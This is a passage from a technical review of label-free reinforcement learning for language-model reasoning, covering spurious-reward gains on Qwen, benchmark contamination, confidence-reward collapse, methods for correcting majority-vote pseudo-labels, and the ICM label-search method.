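If part of a gain has nothing to do with confidence or agreement, a meaningless reward should produce it too. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with five different rewards and otherwise identical settings. One reward was a coin flip for each rollout. Another rewarded only rollouts that matched a wrong majority answer, and a third rewarded any response with something in a box. The training problems were separate from the test problems. The majority labels came from 64 rollouts of the model before this training and stayed fixed. The last column of the table recalculates each gain from a starting score of 64.3%.

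| Reward | MATH-500 after training | Reported gain | Gain from 64.3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold labels | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Majority answer | 76.5% | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Wrong majority answers only | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Format | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

Majority labels beat random rewards by only 5.7 points, and gold labels beat majority labels by 2.0. On AIME 2024, random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points, while gold labels added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, gold labels had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

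In Prabhudesai and colleagues' own comparison, a random reward raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average over five benchmarks from 50.2% to 52.8%. The format reward gave almost exactly the same score on every benchmark. About a third of RENT's gain, which took the average to 57.7%, therefore needs no information about confidence. Majority voting and self-certainty also did better than the random reward, by about three points.

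### Why a random reward can help

Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes a Python program and then predicts its output without being able to run it. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its responses to MATH-500. It got 60.9% of these responses right and 28.0% of the others. Training with any of the weak or spurious rewards raised the share of responses with code reasoning to 90% or more, and 58% of the average gain in accuracy came from problems on which the model switched from plain language to code.

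The same habit can be brought out without training. Starting each response with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, but it lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. In training with gold labels, the model's use of code reasoning first increased, then declined as its plain-language reasoning improved, so this training seems to have done more than reinforce the habit.

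But a random reward does not favour code, so it is not obvious why training should strengthen the habit. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits each update. Once a token's new probability leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2 times its old one, rewards that would push it further out have no effect, and the remaining rewards push it back. A token with probability 0.85 can fall below its lower limit of 0.68 and be pushed back up, but it cannot exceed its upper limit of 1.02, so its probability tends to rise. A token with probability 0.02 can cross either of its limits, 0.016 and 0.024, and be pushed back in either direction, so clipping favours tokens that the model was already likely to write.

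When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, although some runs still improved by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler setting. When two options were equally good, GRPO shifted towards the one that was more likely at the start, whereas the standard method REINFORCE did not.

Other researchers doubt that clipping is the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipping under spurious rewards lowers entropy, but lower entropy alone is not enough to improve a model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one after five billion more tokens. Both learned from the same rollouts with the same random rewards but ended up with different results, so the outcome depends on the model as well as on which responses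 happen to earn reward. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

The effect depends heavily on the model. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random and wrong rewards rarely helped the Llama and OLMo models and sometimes harmed them, and OLMo2-7B gained only from gold labels. Shao and colleagues write in their revised 2026 abstract that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen without a genuine improvement in capability. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, similarly attribute conflicting findings about reinforcement learning to how well a model already suits the task.

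### Problems the model has seen before

Another explanation for the gains on Qwen, from Wu and colleagues, is that its training data included the benchmarks. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

| Problems completed exactly | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
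| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. The exact completions are strong evidence that the model had seen the questions, but the right answers are weaker evidence that it had memorised the answers, because a model that can restore the full question can then solve it normally. Wu and colleagues report similar results for the newer Qwen3 models.

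Contamination matters especially for training without gold labels. If a model has memorised a benchmark answer, that answer is likely to win the vote and have high confidence. The assumption that frequent or confident answers are correct then holds more often on the benchmark than it would on new problems.

To test models on problems they could not have seen, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions of a given length and tested it on another 300. The answers were often long decimals, so an exact match would almost never have earned reward. For an answer a and a correct value b, the reward was therefore

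r = 1 − 0.5 min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With this reward, accuracy rose steadily, and the trained model's average reward exceeded the best of 16 samples from the untrained one. Random rewards and wrong majority labels gave at most small, unstable gains, which shrank further when the expressions had ten steps instead of five. Reversing the correct reward quickly ruined the model.

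Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main reason spurious rewards work on Qwen. Their experiment supports this, but it changes the task from varied competition problems to long arithmetic, where writing a program may help less if nothing runs it. The random reward was all-or-nothing, while the correct one gave partial credit. Most importantly, they did not test any confidence reward or ordinary majority voting, which produces a mixture of right and wrong labels. Their results show that spurious rewards fail on these clean problems, but they do not show that all training without gold labels fails on them.

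### Gains that remain

The best evidence against these criticisms comes from models that spurious rewards do not improve. Zuo and colleagues also applied TTRL to several models outside the Qwen family.

| Single-sample accuracy, before → after TTRL | AMC | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.4 → 31.3 | 43.9 → 61.6 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 19.7 → 28.9 | 52.4 → 57.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 |
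| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 16.3 → 22.9 | 42.3 → 52.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 |

Shao and colleagues had less success when they ran TTRL on ten models with the published code and settings, which they did not tune for each model. It worked consistently on Qwen models but usually brought no gain on other families. The two sets of results may be compatible, because Zuo and colleagues report that unsuitable settings make TTRL fail. In Shao and colleagues' main experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained from informative rewards but not from spurious ones.

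Poor formatting is less likely to explain gains in models that have already learned to reason. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B gained 17.5 points on AIME 2024, and Qwen3-8B with extended thinking gained about ten on the same kind of test. These gains amount to about five and three questions, and Zuo and colleagues drew only four samples per question. They also trained on the test questions, as in all their main experiments.

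Contamination cannot easily explain the gains on AIME 2025 either. Wang and colleagues used TTRL to raise Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on that benchmark from 6.1% to 17.4%, and Wu and colleagues found that the base model completed none of its questions exactly. Gao and colleagues' experiment with a model pretrained on cleaned data is also evidence that the effect is real. Majority voting therefore seems to improve single answers in several model families, but by less than the headline figures for Qwen base models.

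### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Confidence rewards seem to depend more on the starting model. Zhang and colleagues trained base and instruction-tuned models on the 7,500 MATH problems with three rewards: self-certainty, negative token entropy and average log-probability. The base models generally improved for about 20 steps and then declined, in some cases below their starting accuracy, but Qwen2.5-Math kept improving. The instruction-tuned models gained little or got worse.

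The researchers attribute the difference to entropy at the start of training. To test this, they mixed the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version:

θ = rθ_instruct + (1 − r)θ_base

where θ stands for the weights and r for the share taken from the instruction-tuned model.

| Share of instruction-tuned weights | Initial entropy | Result of training with self-certainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
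| 0 | 0.812 | Clear gain |
| 0.05 | 0.828 | Clear gain |
| 0.10 | 0.709 | Clear gain |
| 0.15 | 0.489 | Clear gain |
| 0.20 | 0.436 | Little or no gain |
| 1 | 0.377 | Little or no gain |

The gain disappears once entropy is low, as they predicted. But mixing in instruction-tuned weights probably also improves formatting, and their count of correct answers shows that formatting alone can account for an early gain. Separating the two explanations would require the same count for the mixed models. RENT improved instruction-tuned models, but mostly on questions the models had trained on.

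Zhang and colleagues propose that the later decline occurs because models lose the words that connect or redirect their reasoning, such as "but", "wait" and "because". These words often occur where the next token is uncertain, so a reward for low entropy discourages them. Losing some of them at first helps a model that often reconsiders to finish within the length limit, but losing more makes it continue with its first approach without checking it.

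With self-certainty as the reward, the frequency of transitional words in MATH-500 responses fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps for Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.007 to 0.003 for Qwen2.5-3B. The timing only partly fits the idea that losing these words lowers accuracy, because the sharpest fall came in the first 20 steps, while accuracy was still rising, and for Qwen3-4B the frequency hardly changed after that. To show that the loss causes the decline in accuracy, researchers would have to preserve the words during training and see whether accuracy still declines.

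### Evidence from programming

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, found the same rise and fall outside mathematics. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, already fine-tuned on reasoning traces, on 6,753 programming problems. They used four confidence rewards and, for comparison, a reward for passing test cases. They left out majority voting because correct programs can be written differently and two rollouts rarely match.

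On LiveCodeBench, the entropy reward reached 16.6% at step 30, compared with 15.4% for the test-case reward at step 100. Scores under every confidence reward then levelled off or declined, and the score under self-certainty had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. Average response length under the confidence rewards dropped from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, while it stayed near 5,300 with test cases. The density of reasoning words under the confidence rewards fell by more than half.

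The limit during training was 8,192 tokens, so many early responses were probably cut off before they finished. Learning to write shorter responses would then raise the score at first, but lower it once the model left out necessary reasoning. Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation for mathematics.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether a short period of confidence training before ordinary reinforcement learning improves results, and found no significant benefit. They recommend obtaining checkable rewards where possible and otherwise using confidence rewards only early in training. Agarwal and colleagues had reported better coding results with entropy rewards, close to those with checked answers, but they stopped their runs early. Both sets of results are consistent with these rewards helping early in training. Jin and colleagues used only one small model, so their finding that collapse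 is inevitable may not extend to larger ones.

### Better single answers or wider ability

A higher pass@1 can mean that a model more often gives an answer it could already find, or that it can solve new problems. Comparing pass@1 with maj@k and pass@k helps to tell these apart. Suppose half the problems on a test are like A and half are like B. Before training, pass@1 is 40%, majority voting with very many samples gets 50%, and pass@8 is 97%. If training sharpens every problem completely, all three end at 50%. Pass@1 has risen by ten points, but with eight attempts the model now solves only about half as many problems as before.

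After TTRL on MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-sample accuracy rose by 36.7 points and its majority-vote accuracy over 64 samples (maj@64) rose by 18.8. About half of the single-sample gain therefore came from closing the gap between one sample and the vote. The rest came from corrected majority answers, but the questions were used in training and came from a contaminated benchmark. In Wilson and colleagues' run, majority-vote accuracy on problems outside the training set rose only about a tenth as much as single-sample accuracy.

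A rise in maj@k still does not show that the model has gained new ability, since some of its samples may already have contained the correct answer before training. Pass@k at large k is more informative about new ability, and the few results for confidence rewards are discouraging. At step 80 of Jin and colleagues' runs, the two best confidence rewards scored 26.5% and 26.9% pass@8 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 30.8% for the test-case reward. With the probability gap as the reward, pass@32 on AIME 2024 fell by five questions between steps 80 and 105, from 76.7% to 60.0%.

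Raising pass@k is a demanding test, since even training with gold labels often fails to do it, as in *DeepSeekMath*. The test is appropriate for claims that a model has learned to solve new problems, but a method that only makes single answers more reliable can still be useful, because it avoids having to sample many answers and vote.

### What a convincing study would include

Most of these alternative explanations are cheap to test, compared with the training itself. A study that claims better reasoning without gold labels should:

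- Evaluate the untrained model at its best, with several prompts, worked examples and suitable sampling settings, then apply the same choices to the trained model.
- Count correct answers regardless of format, and report how many responses reach the length limit.
- Train with a format reward and a random reward under the same settings, so that readers can see how much the proposed reward adds.
- Include models from several families, especially ones that random rewards do not improve, and both base and instruction-tuned versions.
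- Test on problems written after the model's training data, or on generated ones, and keep them separate from the training problems. If the method adapts to its test questions, report the results on new questions as well.
- Report pass@1, maj@k and pass@k before and after training.
- Repeat runs with different seeds and use enough questions. With one sample per question and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about nine points on the 30 questions of AIME and two on MATH-500.
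- Continue training past the peak, and state whether gold labels helped to choose the settings or the stopping point.
- Release the trained models and their individual responses, so that others can repeat the evaluation.

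## Methods for keeping consensus from reinforcing errors

Changes to majority-vote training can prevent collapse, so that accuracy levels off instead of falling, or they can replace the wrong label on a problem like B. Blocking updates to answer tokens mainly does the first, while gold labels and reliable tools do both. Re-weighted votes and trained checkers partly do the second, correcting some popular errors under conditions that often don't hold. What a method can do depends on what it adds to the answer counts.

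### Re-weighting the votes

The remedies that need the least compute use the same rollouts but count them differently. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) treats the 64 rollouts for a problem as a network and links two rollouts only if they reach the same answer. A link is stronger when the two texts share more wording and when the model was more confident in both.

CoRE starts by giving every rollout an equal share of the total weight. In each round, it multiplies a rollout's share by the support that rollout receives through its links, then rescales the shares to sum to 1. Eventually one answer holds all the weight and becomes the pseudo-label. Rollouts with that answer receive a reward of up to 1, depending on how well they fit the group, and all others receive 0.

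Suppose n rollouts give the correct answer, with links of strength c, and m rollouts give a wrong one, with links of strength d. Let ρ be the weight on the correct answer divided by the weight on the wrong one. It starts at n/m, and each round changes it to

new ρ = ρ² × c(1 − 1/n) / [d(1 − 1/m)]

Squaring enlarges any lead, so the starting point decides the outcome. The correct answer wins only if

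c/d > (m − 1)/(n − 1)

If all links are equally strong, the larger group wins, as in an ordinary vote. When the correct answer is outvoted four to three, as on problem B, it wins only if the links between correct rollouts are more than 1.5 times as strong as those between incorrect ones. When it is outvoted 24 to eight, they must be 3.3 times as strong.

Similar wording can't supply a factor of 3.3, because under CoRE's settings it can only vary a link's strength between 0.55 and 1, a factor of about 1.8. The rest must come from confidence. If the average log-probability per token is higher by δ in the correct rollouts, the required ratio is multiplied by e^(−δ/0.25). At δ = 0.31, it falls from 3.3 to about 0.95, and the minority wins even without more similar wording. A correct minority can therefore overcome a large deficit only if the model is clearly more confident in the right answer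 on that problem. If it is more confident in the wrong answer, the weighting makes a correction harder.

Mehrish and Vascon tested each ingredient separately on 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The middle two figures in the table are averages over all 42, recalculated from their results for each type of model.

| Way of choosing the label | Average gain over the untrained model |
| --- | --- |
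| Majority vote | 20.4 points |
| Similarity only | 19.5 points |
| Confidence only | 20.5 points |
| CoRE (both) | 21.7 points |

CoRE beat the majority vote in 27 combinations, tied in two and lost in 13. It won on the level-4 problems of MATH-500 with all seven models but lost on the full benchmark with six of them. Its largest lead was 7.5 points, on GPQA with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where it scored 28.7% and majority-vote training ended at 21.2%, below chance. Confidence alone scored 36.2% there.

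Mehrish and Vascon also examined individual labels on 128 of these level-4 problems. CoRE corrected ten wrong majority labels and changed four right ones to wrong ones. In most of the ten cases, the most common answer was an empty box or text that had degenerated into repetition, so a confidence-weighted vote also found the correct answer. Ignoring unreadable answers, as Wilson and colleagues do, would remove some of these wrong labels with no downside. There was only one problem where CoRE succeeded and all the simpler votes failed. In that problem, fourteen rollouts used only one of two angles and answered 35°, while eight correctly added both to get 75°.

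*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCOPE, which also weights votes by confidence, averaged over reasoning steps. SCOPE then splits the rollouts into subgroups and gives each subgroup a label from its own random resample of the votes. When two answers are nearly tied, both can earn reward in the same update, which slows sharpening. SCOPE's average scores exceeded TTRL's by 1.8 to 4.4 points across four models, although Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 1.3 points on MATH-500.

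Du and colleagues reward every answer instead of choosing one. Their distribution-aware reward divides an answer's votes by the average token entropy of its rollouts, rescales the results to add up to 1, and drops very rare answers. A bonus then favours answers that are uncommon but have low entropy. If all the answers have the same entropy, this bonus has no effect under GRPO, because it changes every reward by the same linear rule and GRPO's normalisation cancels the change. A correct minority answer therefore benefits only if the model is more certain of it. The method averaged 2.6 and 2.0 points more than TTRL on two small models.

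### Protecting the answer tokens

Earlier measurements by Ye and colleagues suggested that collapse begins in the answer tokens. Their remedy, outcome-masked GRPO, still computes the reward from the answers but applies the reward-driven update only to tokens outside the answer box, which are the reasoning and the formatting around the answer. The reward is the answer's share of the votes, as in EMPO, plus one point for a readable answer.

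| Average over nine benchmarks | Majority vote, best checkpoint | Outcome-masked GRPO | Gold labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.6% | 35.2% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.9% | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 43.3% | 43.9% |

Removing only the mask lowered these averages by 0.5 to 1.1 points. This comparison understates the mask's value because it uses the best checkpoint of any run that later collapsed, and finding that checkpoint requires gold labels. With the mask, training remained stable for ten passes through the 7,500 MATH problems. Partial masking also kept training stable when answer tokens received a quarter of the usual update, but training degraded slowly at a half and collapsed quickly at three quarters.

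The mask also preserved some variety when Ye and colleagues trained on the test questions. Before training, the Llama model produced at least one correct answer in 16 samples per question for seven of the 30 AIME 2024 questions. That number fell to two after majority-vote training but stayed at seven after outcome-masked GRPO.

The mask does not change which answer is chosen. On problem B, traces that lead to 10 still receive the highest reward, so training can still strengthen the faulty reasoning. The method's other component is more likely to correct the label. For every ordered pair of the eight rollouts, the model reads both traces and writes only a short final answer. This adds 56 answers to the original eight, and the reward depends on each answer's share of all 64.

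These comparisons test whether the model can recognise good reasoning that it rarely produces. Suppose it answers 12 whenever at least one of the two traces reaches 12, and 10 otherwise. Of the 56 pairs, 36 include a trace that reaches 12, so with its 3 original votes, 12 wins with 39 of 64. If the model instead favours the more familiar wrong solution, the comparisons add votes for 10. In the experiments, the leading answer was correct more often with the comparisons on all three models. The comparisons lengthened a training step from 54 to 75 seconds, whereas sampling 64 full rollouts took 272 seconds and gave a lower average score.

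### A checker trained on majority labels

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, go further and train the model to check solutions as well as write them:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem, and the majority answer becomes the provisional label.
2. The model checks up to eight of the majority solutions step by step. Unless more than half of its verdicts are positive, training skips the problem.
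3. The model earns reward for accepting majority solutions and, in an equal number of checks, for rejecting a solution with the rarest answer.
4. Whenever it rejects a solution, it writes six revisions, which earn reward if they reach the majority answer.

On problem B, the third step rewards the model for accepting 10 and rejecting 8, and the correct answer, 12, is not used. The checker can therefore learn to reject 10 only from other problems. On problems where the majority is right, the checker may learn general signs of an error, such as an arithmetic slip, and then find the same signs in a popular wrong solution. This could work when mistakes are unrelated, but it should fail when one false rule decides the majority on many problems, because training would reward the checker for accepting that rule. Errors in majority labels cancel across problems under much the same condition, that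 the mistakes are unrelated.

For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the share of wrong solutions that the checker rejected rose from about 22% to nearly 50% during training, while it rejected only about 5% of correct ones. Where the majority answer had more than a fifth of the votes, the checker rejected about 40% of wrong solutions, so it learned to detect some popular errors but missed more than half of them.

CoVerRL also drops the problems it rejects instead of relabelling them. This raises the share of correct labels without correcting any individual label. If 70% of majority answers are right, rejecting half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones leaves a set that is 82% correct. In the experiment, label accuracy reached about 90%, compared with 70% under TTRL, so the model's own answers probably improved too.

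| Average over four benchmarks | TTRL, first attempt | CoVerRL, first attempt | CoVerRL, after self-correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 33.1% | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.0% | 33.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1% | 43.8% | 45.8% |

CoVerRL's reported gains of 4.7 to 5.9 points over TTRL compare answers after the model has checked and revised them. On first attempts, the gains were 2.7 to 3.8 points, and the checker did not account for all of that. Pan and colleagues also used a looser clipping limit for CoVerRL than for TTRL, which collapsed under the looser limit. When both methods used TTRL's limit, CoVerRL's first-attempt average on the smallest model was 34.4%, only 1.3 points ahead. Discarding problems where the majority answer had less than 20% of the votes raised TTRL's average to 35.2%.

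The checker's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 54.0% to 86.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and to 81.2% and 77.2% for the other two models. Part of this rise is possible without any skill at checking, since the trained Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.8% of the problems at the first attempt and accepting every solution would therefore score about 77%. On AIME 2024, where it solved 14.6%, rejecting every solution would score about 85%, well above the checker's 58.8%. RewardBench provides better evidence because it uses solutions from other sources, and the three models gained between 9.6 and 11.4 points on it.

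Training with a checker can also fail. When Pan and colleagues combined majority labels with an existing verify-and-revise method that did not balance positive and negative examples, the model learned to reject nearly everything, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Ye and colleagues report that training also collapsed quickly when rewards came from ready-made checkers called process reward models, which are separate networks trained to grade each reasoning step.

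### Evidence from code and solvers

Liao and colleagues add evidence that does not depend on the votes. For each rollout, a second model writes a short Python program that recomputes the answer from the problem, using the trace as a hint. An interpreter runs the program, and if the result matches the rollout's answer, that rollout counts as five votes instead of one. On problem B, confirming one rollout with the answer 12 would turn a vote of three against four into seven against four. If one rollout with the answer 10 were then falsely confirmed, 10 would win by eight votes to seven.

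This tool-verified voting beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of five models and three mathematics benchmarks, with average gains of 1.5 to 2.9 points per model. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8%, compared with 15.8% under TTRL, a difference of one or two questions. When the second model judged solutions without running code, the score was 18.3%, so about half of that gain came from the second model's judgement and half from running code.

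Running a program is exact, but the checker can make mistakes when it translates a problem into code. The 1.5-billion-parameter checker judged about three quarters of the rollouts correctly, and fewer than 40% of the rollouts it confirmed were right. This may explain why giving confirmed rollouts extra votes worked better than discarding all unconfirmed ones. A 0.5-billion-parameter checker often just copied the rollout's answer into a print command, so running the program confirmed the answer whether or not it was right. With that checker, a very small model averaged 14.3%, compared with 15.7% under TTRL. Execution also can't reveal an error if the solver and the checker misread the problem in the same way.

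The benefit is much larger when a tool can determine whether an answer is correct. In Knights-and-Knaves puzzles, the task is to work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. Liao and colleagues had the checker turn each puzzle into logical constraints for the solver Z3. TTRL, which relies on majority votes, lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while solver-checked training raised it to 78.5%.

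Using fewer rollouts can offset the extra computation that tool checks require. With 64 rollouts per question on AIME, the checks increased token use by 61% and time by 26%. With 16 rollouts, the method still reached 20.0% and used 60% fewer tokens than TTRL with 64.

He et al. explored a related approach using Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check, and the question includes the target, so no gold label is needed. They report sustained improvement without the collapse typical of intrinsic rewards, and call this preliminary evidence that external rewards can overcome the limits of the model's own confidence.

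How far that conclusion extends depends on how the reward is computed. A program that evaluates the arithmetic checks each expression exactly, regardless of the model's confidence. If the model judges its own expressions, the reward still depends on the model's judgement, although checking an expression is easier than finding one. The result would then probably vary with the model and the wording of the checking prompt, as it does with the checkers above. Countdown is also an unusually favourable case, because most mathematics problems do not state a target that a proposed answer has to hit.

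### Buying a few gold labels

When no tool can settle a question, a person may still be able to answer some of the problems. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, ask which problems are most worth labelling if there is money for only 20% of them. They measure the value of a label by how far it would change the GRPO advantages:

value = √(Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Ãᵢ)²)

where Aᵢ is the advantage of rollout i under the gold label and Ãᵢ its advantage under the majority label. The value is zero on problem A, because the majority is already right. On problem B, with votes of four, three and one, it is 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7 for eight rollouts. If the majority is wrong and no rollout is correct, it is only 2.8. A gold label would cancel a false signal there but give the model nothing to reinforce. The measure therefore favours problems that the model can sometimes solve but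 usually gets wrong.

Computing the value of a gold label requires the label itself, so their method, CARE, has to predict that value. At each training step, a small classifier uses the distribution of answers, the response lengths and the model's internal activations to estimate whether the majority answer is right. CARE keeps the majority labels rated most likely to be right and gives less weight to the less certain ones. For the remaining problems, a second classifier estimates how many of the outvoted rollouts are correct, which determines the value of a gold label. CARE requests gold labels for the problems where they are most valuable and leaves the rest out of the update. Both classifiers learn from the new labels as training continues.

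Wang and colleagues trained three models on DAPO, where 20% amounts to roughly 3,500 labels per pass.

| Average over six benchmarks | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TTRL, no gold labels | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% gold labels, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% gold labels, chosen by true value | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE, 20% gold labels | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
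| All gold labels | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Random labelling brought almost no benefit because the other 80% of the problems kept their majority labels, and the wrong labels among these still caused most runs to collapse. CARE outperformed selection by the true value. Its choices of what to label cannot have been better, so the advantage probably came from also dropping doubtful problems, whereas the comparison method trained on all of them. Dropping these problems also reduced the time per training step by 21%.

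CARE uses gold labels to correct confident errors on the problems it selects. It also drops doubtful problems, which keeps other errors from being reinforced but doesn't correct them. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, CARE needed 40% of the gold labels to match training on all of them.

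## Searching for a consistent set of labels instead

Majority-vote training chooses each pseudo-label from the answers to a single problem, so other problems can affect that label only by changing the model. Label search instead chooses a whole set of labels by how well they fit together, so one problem's label can directly affect another's. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known method of this kind, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), and a January 2026 revision extended it. Shortly before ICM appeared, *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (2025) proposed answering a set of questions jointly without labelled examples, for tasks with a fixed list of possible answers.

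ICM labels claims as True or False. A claim might be that a given solution to a mathematics problem is correct, or that one response to a user is better than another. The model does not have to solve the problem itself, but someone has to supply the claims.

### The score

For a dataset D of claims xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the score is

U(D) = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other claims and their labels) − I(D)

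The sum is the mutual predictability of the labels. To calculate each term, ICM puts all the other labelled claims in the prompt and takes the pretrained model's probability for this claim's label. I(D) counts contradictions. For example, two solutions to the same problem cannot both be True if they end in different answers, and "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be True. The formula sums over both orders, so each contradictory pair counts twice. The constant α sets the weight of mutual predictability.

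Suppose a model is labelling four claims as true or false: 3 × 4 = 12, 3 × 4 = 10, 9 − 2 = 7 and 9 − 2 = 6. If it sees three correct labels and recognises that they mark whether the arithmetic is right, it might give the fourth correct label a probability of 0.8. After three identical labels, it may continue the pattern and give a fourth identical label a probability of 0.9. If the labels are arbitrary, each is hard to guess and might get a probability of, say, 0.4.

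| Labels | Mutual predictability | Contradictory pairs | Score, α = 5 | Score, α = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True, False, True, False (correct) | −0.89 | 0 | −4.5 | −44.6 |
| True, True, True, True | −0.42 | 2 | −6.1 | −25.1 |
| False, False, False, False | −0.42 | 0 | −2.1 | −21.1 |
| True, True, False, False | −3.67 | 1 | −20.3 | −185.3 |

Without the consistency term, giving everything the same label scores higher than the correct labels. With it, the correct labels score higher than labelling everything True only if α is below about 8.5, but Wen and colleagues start with α at 50. This may be why they found that maximising the score still left many contradictions, and why their search also repairs contradictions directly.

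The rules as stated allow every claim to be labelled False, and that labelling has the highest score in the table. Starting the search from a random mix of labels probably helps it avoid this solution. For comparisons, a stricter rule requiring exactly one of the two opposite claims to be True would exclude it.

The consistency rules matter more on some tasks than others. Without them, the search almost always gave every claim the same label on Alpaca, a set of comparisons between assistant responses. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, this rarely happened, and the results were only moderately worse than with the rules.

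### The search

A dataset of N claims has 2^N possible labellings, far too many to try. ICM builds up a good one step by step:

1. Pick eight claims, label them at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, which may already have a label. Unlabelled claims that share a consistency rule with labelled ones get a much higher chance, for example 100 times higher.
3. Give the claim whichever label the model finds more probable with all the other labelled claims in the prompt.
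4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent combination of labels for the pair and adopt the one with the highest score, provided it improves the score.
5. Keep the change if the total score has risen by Δ > 0. If not, keep it with probability e^(Δ/T).
6. Return to step 2.

The temperature T falls as the search proceeds. At iteration n it is

T = max(0.01, 10 / (1 + 0.99 log n))

so it drops from 10 at the start to 1.8 after 100 iterations and 1.3 after 1,000. The logarithm grows so slowly that no realistic search reaches the minimum of 0.01.

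Log-probabilities are never positive, so adding a labelled claim raises the score only if it makes other labels easier to predict or helps remove a contradiction. If α = 50 and a new label has a probability of 0.9 and changes nothing else, the score falls by 5.3. The search then keeps the label with probability 59% at the first iteration, 5% at the hundredth and 2% at the thousandth. Wen and colleagues report that a large α usually gives better labels but makes the search reject many of them. They sometimes lower α to 20 or 30, based on the speed of the search rather than on gold labels.

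The search repairs contradictions before comparing scores, which matters when a correct new label conflicts with wrong old ones. It first tries to change the old labels, so it does not have to reject the new one for conflicting with them. It can also revisit a claim later. When Wen and colleagues deliberately gave all the initial claims the wrong label, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

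Labelling every claim at the start, either at random or with the model's unaided predictions, often trapped the search in a poor solution. With no initial labels, the model had too little context to infer the task.

On sets of 128 claims, the search took 2.0 to 3.9 iterations per label. Under the scoring formula, a set of n labels requires n predictions, each with the rest of the set in the prompt, so each iteration takes more compute as the set grows. The whole set also has to fit in the model's context window, which rules out long inputs.

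### A variant that retrains the model

For larger datasets, Wen and colleagues replace the long prompt with fine-tuning. The scalable variant works as follows:

1. The pretrained model labels every claim without examples. Within each group of related claims, its most confident label stands and the others change to agree with it.
2. The procedure divides the claims into folds and keeps related claims together.
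3. For each fold, it fine-tunes a model on all the other folds, uses that model to relabel the fold, and repairs contradictions as before.
4. It merges the new labels, trains the main model on all of them, and starts the next round from that model.

With five folds, one round takes six fine-tuning runs. Like the original, the variant predicts each label from labels on other claims, but it does not calculate the score or reject changes. It also starts by labelling everything at once, and the original search often got stuck when it started this way.

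### Results on three standard tasks

Wen and colleagues turned three existing datasets into sets of claims. For GSM8K, they sampled several solutions to each problem from language models, and the task was to judge whether each was correct. The gold labels covered both the final answer and the intermediate steps, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked against the reference solution. For TruthfulQA, the model judged individual answers to a question.

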